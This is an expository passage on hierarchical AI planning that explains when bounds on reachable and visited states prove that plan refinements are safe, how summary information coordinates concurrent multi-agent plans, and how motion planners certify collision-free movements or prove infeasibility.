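Removing forbidden steps proves that a safe refinement exists, but not that every refinement is safe. Proving the second claim requires different evidence. Let the visited set $\text{Visit}(s,h)$ contain every state that at least one primitive refinement of an HLA $h$ passes through when started from state $s$, including the first and last states and the states on routes where the robot gets stuck. On the basic map, $\text{Visit}(1,\text{Cross})=\{1,2,3,5,6\}$, which includes the forbidden location.

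The visited set can be much larger than the reachable set. For example, Navigate always ends on the robot's target square, but its visited set contains every square the robot could pass through on the way. If any of those squares is forbidden, some refinement is unsafe, although the robot may still have plenty of safe routes.

For a plan $[h_1,\dots,h_n]$, we can compute an upper bound on the visited set from the optimistic sets $U_0,\dots,U_{n-1}$. If $\text{Visit}^+(s,h)$ contains at least all of $\text{Visit}(s,h)$, let

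$$V^+=\bigcup_{i=1}^{n}\ \bigcup_{s\in U_{i-1}}\text{Visit}^+(s,h_i).$$

If $V^+$ contains no forbidden state, every refinement of the plan is safe. Suppose a refinement passes through a state $t$ while the robot carries out action $h_i$. The robot began $h_i$ in a state $s$ that the earlier actions can reach, and $s$ is in $U_{i-1}$ because the optimistic set contains every reachable state. So $t$ is in $\text{Visit}^+(s,h_i)$ and therefore in $V^+$, which means $t$ is not forbidden.

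Pessimistic sets can't replace the upper bounds in this proof. On the second version of the map, $\{1,4,5\}$ is a true lower bound on what Cross visits and contains nothing forbidden, but another refinement of Cross goes through 2. The starting points must also come from the optimistic sets. With the pessimistic description $\{5\}$ for Cross, a checker would examine Finish only from 5 and miss anything dangerous the robot might do from 6.

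*The Modal Logic of Abstraction Refinement* (2026) describes the same asymmetry for abstractions that merge detailed states into groups. If every execution of the abstract system satisfies a property, so does every execution of the real system. But a suitable execution in the abstract system doesn't guarantee one in the real system, because the abstract system may contain executions that the real one lacks.

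A visited set is often not enough to determine whether a safe refinement exists. If location 4 in the second version of the map led to 6 instead of 5, Cross would have the routes 1-2-5, 1-3-6 and 1-4-6. Its reachable set would still be $\{5,6\}$ and its visited set would still be $\{1,2,3,4,5,6\}$, but there would no longer be a safe route to 7. A planner with both sets, even exact ones, couldn't tell the two maps apart. It also needs information about which routes lead to which end states, and removing the forbidden steps before computing the reachable sets provides it.

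### Which claim needs which bound

| Claim about the plan | Evidence that proves it | Evidence that refutes it |
|---|---|---|
| Some refinement reaches the goal | A lower bound on the reachable set contains a goal state | An upper bound on the reachable set contains no goal state |
| Some safe refinement reaches the goal | A lower bound contains a goal state after removal of all forbidden steps | An upper bound contains no goal state after the same removal |
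| Every refinement is safe | An upper bound on the visited set contains no forbidden state | A lower bound on the visited set contains a forbidden state |
| Every refinement is safe, and some refinement reaches the goal | An upper bound on the visited set contains no forbidden state, and a lower bound on the reachable set contains a goal state | Either claim fails |

On the second version of the map, the first two claims are true and the last two are false. More freedom tends to widen this gap, because each extra refinement can only raise the chance that at least one is safe and lower the chance that all are. In one case from Das and colleagues, every shortest route was safe, but some routes one step longer were not. On the randomly generated maps, the researchers had placed the hazard on the shortest route, so the permitted routes were never all safe, but the program still found a safe one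 in 72 of the 90 searches. Of the ten maps with 100 regions, six had a safe route among the shortest ones, and all ten had one when the robot could take up to four extra steps.

The claim the operator needs depends on who chooses the details. As Das and colleagues point out, a safe route guarantees safe execution only if the robot can be made to follow it. If a separate navigation program picks the route, the operator needs the stronger claim, but the certificate has to cover only the routes that program can choose. A program that always takes the shortest route therefore needs a much smaller proof than one that may take detours.

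The operator can also build the restrictions into the navigation program, so that it never steps into location 2. On the second version of the map, all the program's remaining routes are safe. But unless the command also specifies that Cross must end at 5, the program may still take the robot to 6, where Finish is impossible. The robot is then safe but fails to reach the goal.

In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error, a policy often picks the details partly by chance. Researchers call an HLA of this kind an option. Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, define an option's safety as the probability that every step of its execution is safe:

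$$P(\text{safe}\mid s,o)=\mathbb{E}\left[\prod_{t=0}^{T-1}P(\text{safe}\mid s_t,a_t)\right].$$

Here $T$ is the number of steps, and the average is over all the ways the option $o$ might unfold from $s$. If a policy chose among the three routes of Cross on the second map with equal probability, the option would be safe with probability $2/3$. Small risks add up over a long option. If each of 20 steps is 99 percent safe, the whole option is about 82 percent safe.

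Ascari and colleagues train a program to estimate this probability from experience, and make the agent less likely to choose options with low estimates. They tested it in a simulated city with pedestrians near a school and a military zone that is always off limits. On the larger of two maps, an agent that learned the estimates as it went along committed 87 percent fewer violations than one that used the same options without the estimates. However, an estimated probability doesn't prove that a safe refinement exists or that every refinement is safe.

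In *Learning to Drive Safely with Hybrid Options* (2025), a virtual driver may begin a manoeuvre only if a model predicts that the manoeuvre will stay safe throughout, and it breaks off the manoeuvre as soon as a new prediction shows it to be unsafe. This gives some protection when the first prediction was wrong. But if a robot can break off an action, the action may end partway through. If the robot could abandon Cross at location 3 or 4, those locations would belong in the reachable set, and the rest of the plan would have to work from there as well.

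### How much abstraction is left?

The statement "Cross can end at 5 or 6" is true whatever the robot has to avoid along the way. But once the forbidden steps are removed, the description of Cross depends on which locations are forbidden, so it may change as people move around the building. If each of 20 locations can be free or blocked, there are $2^{20}$ combinations, about a million, which is too many to prepare a separate description of every HLA for each.

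Upper bounds on the visited sets can save most of this work. If an HLA's visited bound from some state contains nothing forbidden, none of its refinements from there uses a forbidden step. Removing those steps leaves its reachable set unchanged, so its old pessimistic description is still true. On the map, Finish visits only 5 and 7 when it starts from 5. With location 2 forbidden, the planner can keep the old description of Finish and has to recompute only that of Cross. (Planners for actions that overlap in time store related information as in-conditions, which must hold throughout an action.)

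The planner can also refine only the actions that might enter a forbidden state. Suppose a plan has ten HLAs with five primitive refinements each, and only one of the ten has a visited bound that contains a forbidden state. The planner replaces that HLA with each of its five refinements, discards the unsafe ones and checks whether the rest of the plan still works, using the old descriptions of the other nine HLAs. It has at most five plans to check. If all ten HLAs have forbidden states in their visited bounds and none has a useful new description, the planner may have to check nearly ten million combinations.

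## What must be recorded about an action's duration when several actions overlap?

What happens in the middle of an action matters only if it is forbidden, unless the action overlaps with another. For example, a machine is as available after a technician services it as it was before, so a description of the end state shows no change. But a colleague who tries to use it during the service will fail.

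Clement and Durfee (1999), in *Theory for Coordinating Concurrent Hierarchical Planning Agents Using Summary Information*, proposed labelling each HLA with the conditions that must or may apply after refinement. Clement, Durfee and Barrett (2007), in *Abstract Reasoning for Planning and Coordination*, extended this into a planner for several agents that share equipment but have separate goals and hierarchies.

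### Actions with a duration

Clement and colleagues call their actions concurrent hierarchical plans and define each as a list of seven parts:

$$\langle \text{pre},\ \text{in},\ \text{post},\ \text{usage},\ \text{type},\ \text{subplans},\ \text{order}\rangle.$$

The preconditions must hold when the action starts and the postconditions when it ends. The in-conditions must hold at every moment between the start and the end. Usage is the amount of each resource the action takes. Some resources, such as fuel, are used up, while others, such as a vehicle, become free again when the action ends.

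A plan's type is "primitive", "and" or "or". An "and" plan requires all its subplans, and its order limits when they can run. Subplans with no order between them may overlap. An "or" plan requires exactly one of its subplans, so an "or" plan with two subplans is an HLA with two alternative refinements.

An execution fixes a start time, a finish time and a choice at every "or". It succeeds if every condition holds when required, every resource stays within its limits and all the chosen subplans succeed.

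An in-condition is also an effect, because the action makes it true just after starting. Suppose "move part A" has the in-condition "transport 1 is not free". A second move with the same in-condition doesn't contradict the first, so the model allows one transport to carry two loads to different places at once. Clement and colleagues split each move into two halves, with the transport still free during the first and taken during the second. Two overlapping moves will then usually contradict each other, but not if they start, change halves and end at exactly the same moments. A simpler solution, which Clement and colleagues also mention, is to treat the transport as a resource with a capacity of one.

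### Collecting conditions from every refinement

The modeller usually writes conditions only for primitive actions. A program then works up the hierarchy, computing a summary of each high-level action from the summaries of its immediate subplans.

Each condition in a summary has two labels. The first is "must" if the condition applies however the agent refines the HLA, and "may" if it might apply only under some refinements. The second gives the condition's timing. A precondition is "first" if the action needs it right at the start, a postcondition is "last" if it becomes true right at the end, and an in-condition is "always" if it holds throughout. Any other condition is "sometimes".

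For an "or" plan, the program collects the conditions of all the alternatives. A condition remains "must" only if it is "must" in every alternative, and an in-condition remains "always" only if it is "always" in every alternative.

Clement (2002), in *Abstract Reasoning for Multiagent Coordination and Planning*, gives a small example from a factory that makes part G out of parts A and B. It can use machine M1, with transport 1 bringing the parts, or machine M2, with transport 2. These are some of the conditions:

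| Condition | Make G on M1 | Make G on M2 | Make G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before: part A is available | must, first | must, first | must, first |
| Before: transport 1 is free | must, first | – | may, first |
| Before: transport 2 is free | – | must, first | may, first |
| Before: M1 is available | must, sometimes | – | may, sometimes |
| Before: M2 is available | – | must, sometimes | may, sometimes |
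| During: M1 is unavailable | must, sometimes | – | may, sometimes |
| After: part G is available | must, last | must, last | must, last |

The machine's availability is a "sometimes" precondition because the agent has to move the parts before it needs the machine.

For an "and" plan, the program also checks how the subplans affect one another. The factory makes part H by first making G and then turning G into H on M2. The second step needs G, but the first step always supplies it, so G is not a precondition of "make H". It is not a postcondition either, because the second step uses it up. Only the summary in-conditions record that G exists briefly, because they cover the time between the action's start and end, much as a visited set does.

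The last column of the table no longer shows which conditions belong together. If transport 1 and M1 are busy, the agent can still make G on M2, but if transport 1 and M2 are busy, neither alternative works. In both cases, the summary shows only that one transport and one machine the agent may need are unavailable.

This loss can also turn a "must" into a "may". Every way of making H needs M2 to be available beforehand, but the summary of "make H" lists that precondition as "may". The first step, "make G", may end by releasing M2, but only if it took M2 earlier, so M2 had to be available anyway. The summary of "make G" doesn't record this connection, so it looks as if the release could supply the machine for the second step. Recording which conditions occur together would fix this, but Clement and colleagues point out that the program would then have to search through combinations and orderings,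 much as a planner does. They accept the loss so that they can compute the summaries of conditions in polynomial time.

### Every refinement, or perhaps some refinement

Clement and colleagues use the summaries in two tests. Both take a set of summaries and any ordering constraints between the plans.

- **CanAnyWay** is true if, for every set of plans with these summaries, every execution that obeys the ordering succeeds.
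- **MightSomeWay** is true if, for at least one set of plans with these summaries, at least one execution that obeys the ordering succeeds.

If CanAnyWay is true, the agents' actual plans succeed under every choice of refinements and every timing that the ordering allows. This is stronger than saying that every refinement is safe, because it also rules out getting stuck.

If MightSomeWay is false, no refinement of the actual plans works, so the planner can discard them, as it does under the rejection theorem of angelic semantics. If MightSomeWay is true, the actual plans may still have no refinement that works, because the plans that succeed may be different ones with the same summaries.

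Neither test proves that a particular plan has some working refinement, as the commitment theorem does. Clement and colleagues mention that one could define a "CanSomeWay" test but don't see how it would help the search. Clement adds that its meaning is unclear when actions overlap, because "some way" could refer to the choice of refinements or to their timing.

A summary of power use shows the difference between "every", "some" and "none" more clearly. A rover on Mars can drive from A to B by three routes. The direct route draws a steady 4 watts, and the other two peak at 6, so the summary records a peak between 4 and 6 watts. No route works with 3 watts available, at least one works with 4, and all of them work with 6. If the summary recorded only that the peak lies between 0 and 6 watts, the planner couldn't rule out the drive when only 3 watts are available.

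The tests on conditions look for cases where one plan makes a condition false when another needs it to be true, which Clement and colleagues call "clobbering" the condition. CanAnyWay fails if any plan may clobber any condition of another, or if a plan might fail on its own. MightSomeWay fails only if one plan must clobber a "must" condition of another. With $n$ plans and $c$ conditions per plan, either check takes on the order of $n^2c^2$ steps.

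Clement and colleagues report that the CanAnyWay check is sound and complete, so it returns true exactly when the definition is satisfied. Their check for MightSomeWay never rejects plans that could work, but it accepts some that can't. Suppose a cleaner switches off the light, and then two technicians each need it on before they start and leave it on when they finish. Whoever starts first finds it off, so no order works. But the program compares plans in pairs, and for each technician it finds that the other might have switched the light on in time, so it doesn't detect that the conflict is unavoidable. An exact check would have to search an exponential number of schedules.

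The incorrect "may" label on M2 causes a similar error. If another agent takes M2 out of service permanently before "make H" begins, no refinement of "make H" can succeed. MightSomeWay is still true, because according to the summary M2 might not be needed. It remains true when the planner replaces "make H" with its two steps, and becomes false only after the planner chooses a machine for making G.

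These errors don't lead to wrong plans. The planner uses MightSomeWay only to decide what to discard, and accepts a set of plans only when CanAnyWay is true. If CanAnyWay is false and MightSomeWay is true, the planner adds an ordering constraint, rules out an alternative or replaces an HLA with its subplans, and then tests again. Clement and colleagues report that the search as a whole is sound and complete. A solution here is a set of plans without conflicts, so whether it achieves anything useful depends on the agents' initial hierarchies.

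### Three managers in one factory

The full factory example has three managers. The production manager wants to make H. The facilities manager must service M1 and M2, in either order, with a single tool. The inventory manager must move part C to the dock and parts D and E into bins. All three managers need the two transports, and neither machine can make parts while it is being serviced.

The planner starts with the three top-level plans and no ordering between them. CanAnyWay is false, because the facilities manager might take M2 out of use when the production manager needs it, or two managers might want the same transport. MightSomeWay is true, so the planner goes on to put maintenance before production, which removes the conflicts between those two. Production may still conflict with inventory over the transports, so the planner also puts production before inventory, which makes CanAnyWay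 true.

The managers can carry out this schedule without settling any details in advance. The production manager may choose either machine for G at the last moment, and the facilities manager may service the machines in either order. But only one manager works at a time, so the whole schedule takes 210 time units, with 90 each for maintenance and production and 30 for inventory.

To let the managers work at the same time, the planner has to refine their plans. It can then start production on one machine during the service of the other, for example. Clement and colleagues report three solutions:

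| Level of detail | Computing time | Length of schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Top-level plans | 1.9 seconds | 210 |
| Intermediate | 69 seconds | 180 |
| More detailed | 667 seconds | 170 |

If one time unit is a minute, the first refinement saves half an hour of factory time and takes about one minute to compute. The second saves ten minutes and takes ten minutes to compute. It also commits the managers to more details, which leaves them less room to adapt if a machine breaks down.

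### How much search the summaries save

Clement and colleagues calculate the possible savings for a hierarchy in which every HLA has $b$ subplans, all of them required. At level $i$ there are $b^i$ plans, and the number of ways to arrange them in time grows roughly as $k^{b^i}$ for some constant $k$. If the planner finds a solution at level $i$ and doesn't have to go down to the lowest level $d$, its search space shrinks by a factor of

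$$k^{\,b^d-b^i}.$$

With $b=3$ and $k=2$, there are 8 arrangements at level 1 and about 134 million at level 3. The saving is doubly exponential because the exponent grows exponentially with depth.

Summaries at higher levels can contain more conditions because they collect them from everything below. But there are fewer plans to compare at those levels, and in the worst case the two effects cancel out, so checking one arrangement takes about the same amount of computation at every level. If many subplans have conditions on the same facts, those conditions merge into single entries, and checks at higher levels take less computation.

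Knoblock showed earlier that hierarchy can make search linear if the subproblems are independent. This calculation allows them to interact, but it requires a solution at an abstract level. As in the factory, that solution may take much longer to carry out than the best one.

According to Clement and colleagues, summaries can give an exponential speed-up if solutions exist at abstract levels, if summaries shrink towards the top of the hierarchy, or if some alternatives cause fewer conflicts than others. If none of these is true, the planner does extra work to compute and compare summaries without any benefit.

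The search was tested on 24 evacuation problems, in which two to four vehicles collect people from up to twelve places along single-lane roads. In one example, two vehicles need 16 steps if one finishes before the other starts. The best plan takes 7 steps, with one vehicle waiting a single step to let the other pass.

A planner that used summaries to choose between alternatives, and to decide which plan to refine next, found the best solution to 13 of the 24 problems within 3,500 search states. A planner without summaries that always worked on the plan with the fewest alternatives found it for 12, and planners that chose alternatives depth-first found it for only three. On most of the problems these first two planners solved, the one with summaries searched between a tenth and a hundredth as many states as the other. Clement and colleagues counted states to avoid unfair comparisons between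 different programs. This count excludes the time the planner spends comparing summaries at each state, so the difference in running time may be smaller.

A second set of experiments covered 80 problems in which two to five Mars rovers share narrow paths and a radio channel. The schedules contained between 180 and 1,300 tasks, and the scheduling program ASPEN solved them with and without summaries. When the channel was the only possible source of conflict between moving rovers, every movement used it, so each HLA needed just one entry for it. With summaries, ASPEN then found abstract solutions almost immediately. When only the paths could cause conflict, almost no entries merged. Summaries still helped on most problems, but on many others they made ASPEN notably slower, because the solution lay deep in the hierarchy and ASPEN had wasted time at the levels above.

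A modeller can predict this, because the program computes the summaries before planning starts. Clement and colleagues suggest fully refining such hierarchies from the outset, but they leave testing this to later work.

Summaries can also reduce the amount of data that agents send one another. Clement and colleagues consider a hierarchy ten levels deep, with three subplans per HLA, a kilobyte of summary for each, and the solution at level 5. If each message takes a second to arrive and the network carries 100 kilobytes per second, their formula gives a delay of about 41 minutes for sending everything at once, about six minutes for sending one task at a time, and 40 seconds for sending two levels at a time. In the small factory example, however, the summaries hardly shrink towards the top, and sending everything at once is usually fastest.

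### Summaries and angelic descriptions

On the map with seven locations, a summary of Cross covers the middle of the action, which the reachable set leaves out. But like the visited set, the summary doesn't record which route ends where, so it isn't enough to tell whether a safe route to 5 exists.

The search can still find out by refining Cross. To forbid location 2, we can add an artificial action that lasts for the whole plan and has the in-condition "the robot is not at 2". "Cross, then Finish" then fails CanAnyWay because the robot may pass through 2 or end at 6, where Finish is impossible. The planner rules out the routes 1-2-5 and 1-3-6. On the second version of the map, 1-4-5 remains and passes the test. On the basic map, no route remains, so the planner rejects the plan.

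An angelic planner with suitable descriptions can accept the second version without this search, because it will choose the route itself. But no manager in the factory controls the others' choices. A pessimistic description of "make H" might prove that production can go ahead on M1 while the facilities manager services M2, but the production manager could still decide to make G on M2. CanAnyWay rejects that arrangement until the production manager has given up the option of using M2 during the service.

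## What can be guaranteed when a robot's motions may collide partway through an action?

For a robot arm, "the arm touches nothing" is an in-condition, because it must hold throughout each movement. On a map where the robot jumps from one location to the next, a planner can enforce such conditions by removing every primitive step that ends in a forbidden state. But a real arm passes through infinitely many positions during even its smallest movement, so the planner has to check each primitive action along its whole length to rule out collisions.

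### A shelf with one free grasp

Suppose a robot has to put a book on a shelf and then take a bottle from the same shelf. The bottle stands in a corner, and the arm can reach it only from the front. If a task planner records only which object is on which surface, it can't rule out this order. The action "take the bottle" requires the bottle to be on the shelf and the gripper to be empty, and both are true after the robot puts down the book. But if the book is in front of the bottle, it blocks the arm.

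The gripper may fit around the bottle, in which case checking the arm's starting and final positions finds no collision. The book is in the way only during the movement between those positions.

If the book fits somewhere on the shelf without blocking the bottle, the plan has a working refinement, and the planner only needs to choose that spot. If every spot blocks the bottle, the robot has to take the bottle first.

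Shah and Srivastava (2021), in *An Anytime Hierarchical Approach for Stochastic Task and Motion Planning*, note that placing a cup on a table corresponds to infinitely many motion problems, one for each position of the cup, so a planner can't try them all. They also object that the angelic planner of Marthi and colleagues fails to compute accurate plans in models without the downward refinement property (DRP). The objection doesn't affect the theory, because every high-level solution can be refined when the pessimistic descriptions are true. But it does affect most symbolic models of robots, because a true pessimistic description of "take the bottle" has to guarantee a collision-free movement, and a list of objects and surfaces doesn't contain enough information to do so.

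### Motion planners at the bottom of the hierarchy

Wolfe and colleagues extend the hierarchy down to the robot's movements. Each primitive action moves one part of the robot, and its model is a program instead of a list of preconditions and effects. To check whether the arm can move to certain joint angles, the program builds a collision map of the current state, with the book where the plan has just put it. It then calls a sampling-based motion planner, which tries random joint angles and connects them with short movements until it has a path to the target. The cost of the action is the length of that path times a constant. If the motion planner finds no path, the action counts as inapplicable.

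The hierarchical planner can then treat the blocked bottle like any other dead end and try another spot for the book or another order. According to Wolfe and colleagues, the planner will, with high probability, find a good plan that is guaranteed to be feasible. This guarantee covers the modeled shapes and positions of the robot and objects, but not forces or sensor errors.

A call to an arm planner takes tens of milliseconds, so 100,000 calls at 30 milliseconds each would take 50 minutes. SAHTN saves time by reusing earlier results when the relevant facts match. But if the modeller leaves a nearby object off the list of relevant facts, SAHTN may reuse a path that it computed before the object was there, and the arm could hit it. The proof that SAHTN works therefore assumes that the list is complete.

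In tests modelled on a prototype PR2 robot, SAHTN used one arm to move randomly placed objects between two tables. Wolfe and colleagues compared it with a version that doesn't reuse results in this way and with a hierarchical search that examines plans in order of cost. SAHTN's advantage grew with the number of objects, and on the larger problems it was the only one of the three to finish within ten minutes.

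The times are averages over three runs. In two runs, unlucky sampling left a planner without a solution, so Wolfe and colleagues discarded those runs and repeated them. Discarding them is reasonable when measuring running time, but the failures show that such a planner can fail on a solvable problem. Suppose 5 percent of the spots on the shelf leave the bottle within reach, and the planner tries 20 random spots for the book. The probability that all 20 block the bottle is $0.95^{20}$, or about 36 percent. SAHTN keeps the same sampled positions throughout a run to reuse more results, so only a new run with new samples would help.

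### Reporting the obstacle to the task planner

*Combined Task and Motion Planning Through an Extensible Planner-Independent Interface Layer* (Srivastava, Fang and colleagues, 2014) keeps the task planner and the motion planner separate and connects them with a third program. The task planner works with names, such as "a position from which the robot can grasp the bottle", instead of numbers. The connecting program replaces each name with sampled values and calls the motion planner. If it can't find values that work for the whole plan, it determines which objects are in the way and adds a fact such as "the book obstructs the bottle" to the task planner's description of the state. The task planner then makes a new plan, which may start by moving the book.

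This works like an optimistic description that tightens with each failure. At first every grasp counts as possible, and each collision rules something out. But a failure with 20 sampled grasps shows only that those 20 don't work. If the task planner treats "the book obstructs the bottle" as true of every grasp, it may wrongly conclude that the problem has no solution. So when the task planner runs out of plans, the connecting program deletes the facts it has collected and starts again with new samples.

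### What happens between the samples

A motion planner builds its path from short movements and has to check each one for collisions, usually by testing a finite number of positions along the way. *pRRTC* (2025), a motion planner for graphics processors, might divide a movement into 32 positions. It checks them all at once and accepts the movement if none collides.

Checking a motion only at sampled positions can miss a collision between two samples. Suppose a robot the size of a point moves in a straight line, and the planner checks its position every 4 cm. A post 3 cm thick can fit between two neighbouring samples, so the planner finds no collision and accepts a path through the post. Checking every 2 cm would reveal this post but could miss one that is 1.5 cm thick.

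The planner can avoid this by measuring the distance to the nearest obstacle, called the clearance, at each sample. If the samples are 4 cm apart and each has at least 2 cm of clearance, the post doesn't fit between them. No point on the path is more than 2 cm from the nearest sample, so at worst the robot touches an obstacle exactly halfway between two samples, and if every sample has more than 2 cm of clearance, it can't touch one at all.

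The same idea works for a robot that has a shape and can turn. Let $d(q)$ be the clearance when the robot is in position $q$, and let $L$ be an upper bound on how far any point of the robot travels between $q_1$ and $q_2$. The whole movement is free of collisions if

$$L < d(q_1)+d(q_2).$$

To see why, take any position $q$ along the way. Suppose no point of the robot travels more than $\ell_1$ from $q_1$ to $q$, or more than $\ell_2$ from $q$ to $q_2$, where $\ell_1+\ell_2=L$. A movement of length $\ell_1$ can reduce the clearance by at most $\ell_1$, so $d(q)\ge d(q_1)-\ell_1$. Looking back from the other end, $d(q)\ge d(q_2)-\ell_2$. Adding the two and dividing by 2 gives

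$$d(q)\ \ge\ \frac{d(q_1)+d(q_2)-L}{2}\ >\ 0.$$

*ART-TEB* (Lee and Kim, 2025) uses this condition to plan paths for wheeled robots. Its bound is $L=\Delta d+R\,\Delta\theta$, the distance the robot drives plus its radius times the angle it turns, in radians. For example, if a robot with a 30 cm radius drives 10 cm and turns 0.2 radians, $L$ is 16 cm, so clearances of 10 cm at the start and 7 cm at the end are enough to prove the movement safe.

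With clearances of 10 cm and 5 cm, the condition fails, although the movement may still be safe. The planner then splits the movement in half and checks each half with $L$ = 8 cm. Both halves pass if the clearance at the midpoint is more than 3 cm.

For an arm, $L$ is harder to calculate because turning the shoulder moves the hand much further when the arm is stretched out than when it is folded. A single bound for all postures is often far too large.

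The condition also takes a lot of computation to use in tight spaces. If the clearance is 1 mm throughout, each piece of the path has to be shorter than 2 mm, so the planner must divide a one-metre movement into more than 500 pieces. When the robot grips something or sets it down, the clearance is zero and the condition can never hold, so the planner has to treat intended contact separately. Wolfe and colleagues had their robot raise or lower its torso when picking up or placing an object, because their arm planner had problems with contacts.

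Lee and Kim stop splitting once a piece is below a minimum length, so some very short pieces may remain unproved. Their planner succeeded up to 3.12 times as often as the planners they compared it with, but that measures performance in practice and doesn't prove anything about those remaining pieces.

Amice, Werner and Tedrake (2023), in *Certifying Bimanual RRT Motion Plans in a Second*, check that a motion is collision-free without bounding how far the robot's points travel. They use the fact that two convex shapes, such as a box around the forearm and a shelf board, are apart exactly when a plane fits between them. The plane may have to move as the arm moves, so their program searches for a plane whose position and tilt are polynomials in time $t$, and then proves that each shape stays on its own side for every $t$ from 0 to 1.

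This comes down to proving that certain polynomials are positive, which is easy if one can write them using squares. Suppose the distance in metres from a corner of the forearm to a fixed plane is

$$t^2-t+0.3=\left(t-\tfrac12\right)^2+0.05.$$

A square is never negative, so the corner stays at least 5 cm from the plane throughout the movement, including between samples.

Amice and colleagues took just over a second on a laptop to prove that a movement of two arms with 12 joints in total was safe. Their method also distinguished a safe movement from one that scraped a shelf, although the two differed by at most 20 mm. It never accepts a movement that collides in the model, but it may fail to prove that a safe one is safe. It also can't account for anything missing from the model, such as a cable hanging from the forearm.

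### A failed search is not a proof

If a planner has checked a movement along its whole length, it has proved that a collision-free refinement exists, so it can add the end state to the action's pessimistic description. But if a sampling-based planner finds no path, it can't remove the end state from the optimistic description, because these planners are only probabilistically complete. Given enough time, they will find a path if one exists, but they can never prove that none exists.

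If the only way to the bottle leads through a gap that takes up one millionth of all possible arm postures, a planner that tries 100,000 random postures has about a 90 percent chance of missing the gap. If the hierarchical planner treats this failure as proof that the bottle is out of reach, it may discard the only plan that works. In *Infeasibility Proofs in Task and Motion Planning*, Li and Dantam likewise write that the completeness of the motion planner affects what information can pass between the task level and the motion level.

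To reject a movement for certain, the planner needs an infeasibility proof. Such proofs use the robot's configuration space, in which each joint angle is one coordinate. An arm with six joints has a six-dimensional configuration space, and every posture is a point in it. Li and Dantam (2024), in *Scaling Motion Planning Infeasibility Proofs*, define an infeasibility proof as a closed surface that separates the start from the goal and consists entirely of colliding postures. They describe the surface by an equation $M(q)=0$, with

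$$M(q_{\text{start}})\,M(q_{\text{goal}})<0.$$

Since $M$ has opposite signs at the start and the goal, every path between them must pass through a point where $M$ is zero, and the robot collides at that point.

For example, suppose a point robot stands at the centre of a round room whose wall extends from 0.9 to 1.1 metres from the centre. The goal is outside, 2 metres from the centre. The function $M(x,y)=x^2+y^2-1$ is −1 at the start and 3 at the goal, so every path between them crosses the circle where $M=0$. That circle has a radius of 1 metre and lies inside the wall.

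A suitable surface is much harder to find in six dimensions. Li and Dantam run an ordinary motion planner and divide the postures it samples into those it can connect to the start and all others. They train a classifier to separate the two groups and use the boundary between them as a candidate surface. Their program then checks points on this surface for collisions. If some are collision-free, it adds them to the motion planner's samples, which may lead to a path or to a better surface. Li and Dantam also prove that, when no path exists, the learned surface converges to an infeasibility proof exponentially fast as the number of sampled postures grows.

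The method in *Learning Proofs of Motion Planning Infeasibility* (Li and Dantam, 2021) worked for arms with three and four joints. The 2024 version runs on a graphics processor and averaged 8 and 22 seconds on two problems with five joints, and just under a minute on each of two problems with six. Li and Dantam expect proofs for seven joints to be practical on more powerful hardware but didn't test any. The robot in Wolfe and colleagues' experiments has a seven-jointed arm on a moving base.

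*Towards Kinematic Actionable Infeasibility Detection in Motion Planning* (Rath, Jindal and Thomas, 2026) traces obstacle boundaries in configuration space instead of learning a surface. This also shows which obstacles block the way. In the shelf example, the proof would identify the book, which is the information Srivastava and colleagues' task planner needs. The method took 3 to 7 seconds with four joints and 82 to 261 seconds with five. With six joints, the graphics processor ran out of memory.

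These programs also sample the surface or boundary at a finite resolution, so they can miss a narrow gap in the obstacles, just as a collision checker can miss a thin post. They then make the opposite error and report that a possible movement is impossible. In one of Rath and colleagues' examples, a resolution of 0.3 gives a false proof of infeasibility, while the finer resolution of 0.1 gives the correct answer.

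A simpler method has the same weakness. *An Incremental Sampling and Segmentation-Based Approach for Motion Planning Infeasibility* (Thomas, Mastrogiovanni and Baglietto, 2025) divides the configuration space into cells and treats them all as free at first. It then samples colliding postures until the blocked cells separate the start from the goal. But a cell with one colliding posture may still contain a gap that the robot could pass through.

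It is also hard to get independent evidence that a problem has no solution. To confirm that their test problems had none, Rath and colleagues ran an ordinary motion planner for 30 minutes and found no path. This makes infeasibility likely, but infeasibility proofs are supposed to replace this kind of evidence.

The guarantees also depend on the robot's size in the model. To prove that a movement is safe, a modeller can make the robot slightly too large, so that any error is on the safe side. To prove that a movement is infeasible, the modeller has to make the robot slightly too small. If the planner uses the enlarged robot for both proofs, it may wrongly conclude that a narrow but passable gap is closed.

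A correct proof that the arm can't get from one posture to another is not enough for a task planner to reject an action such as "take the bottle", because the bottle has many possible grasps and the robot can attempt each from many places on the floor. At a minute per proof, ruling out twenty sampled grasps would take about 20 minutes and leave all other grasps unchecked. To reject the action from a given base position, the planner needs a surface of colliding postures that separates the arm's starting posture from every possible grasp.

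### Bounding every path through a region

Vega-Brown and Roy's region actions already constrain the whole movement, because $a_{ij}$ includes only paths that stay in region $R_i$ until they reach $R_j$. If the regions contain only collision-free positions, a finite upper bound on the cost of $a_{ij}$ from a given start proves that a collision-free path exists, and an infinite lower bound proves that none exists.

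Simple geometry is often enough to calculate these bounds without planning a path. For example, a point robot might have to cross an empty rectangular room 4 metres wide, where the cost is the length of its path. It starts in a doorway that runs from 0 to 1 metre along the left wall and leaves through one that runs from 3 to 4 metres along the right wall. The closest points of the two doorways are $\sqrt{4^2+2^2}$, or about 4.5, metres apart, so no crossing can be shorter. The worst starting point is the 0-metre end of the left doorway, which is $\sqrt{4^2+3^2}=5$ metres from the nearest point of the right doorway, so the robot can always cross in at most 5 metres.

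The upper bound guarantees a path from every point in the left doorway to some point in the right one, but not to a particular one. If the next action works from only part of the right doorway, the planner can't add the two upper bounds, because the first path may end outside that part. It can still add the lower bounds. This rule for upper bounds is stricter than the commitment theorem, which uses sets in which the robot can reach every state, so the planner can choose one that suits the next action.

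For a search with these bounds to find the best plan, Vega-Brown and Roy require the abstraction to be admissible. This means that every primitive plan a high-level action stands for must also belong to at least one of the action's refinements, and both cost bounds must be true. Refinement then never loses a plan, and the planner discards plans only when the bounds prove that it doesn't need them.

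This version of Angelic Hierarchical A* finds a lowest-cost primitive plan in finite time if the abstraction is admissible, a solution exists, and the lower bound on every action's cost is above zero. If the abstraction is not admissible, the plan is only guaranteed to be hierarchically optimal.

They tested the method on a puzzle in which a robot has to cross a plane divided by doors, each of which opens only when the robot presses a particular switch. With six doors, the robot can press the switches in 720 different orders. To get a lower bound on the cost, the planner calculates the shortest network that connects all the switches, which is much easier than finding the shortest tour.

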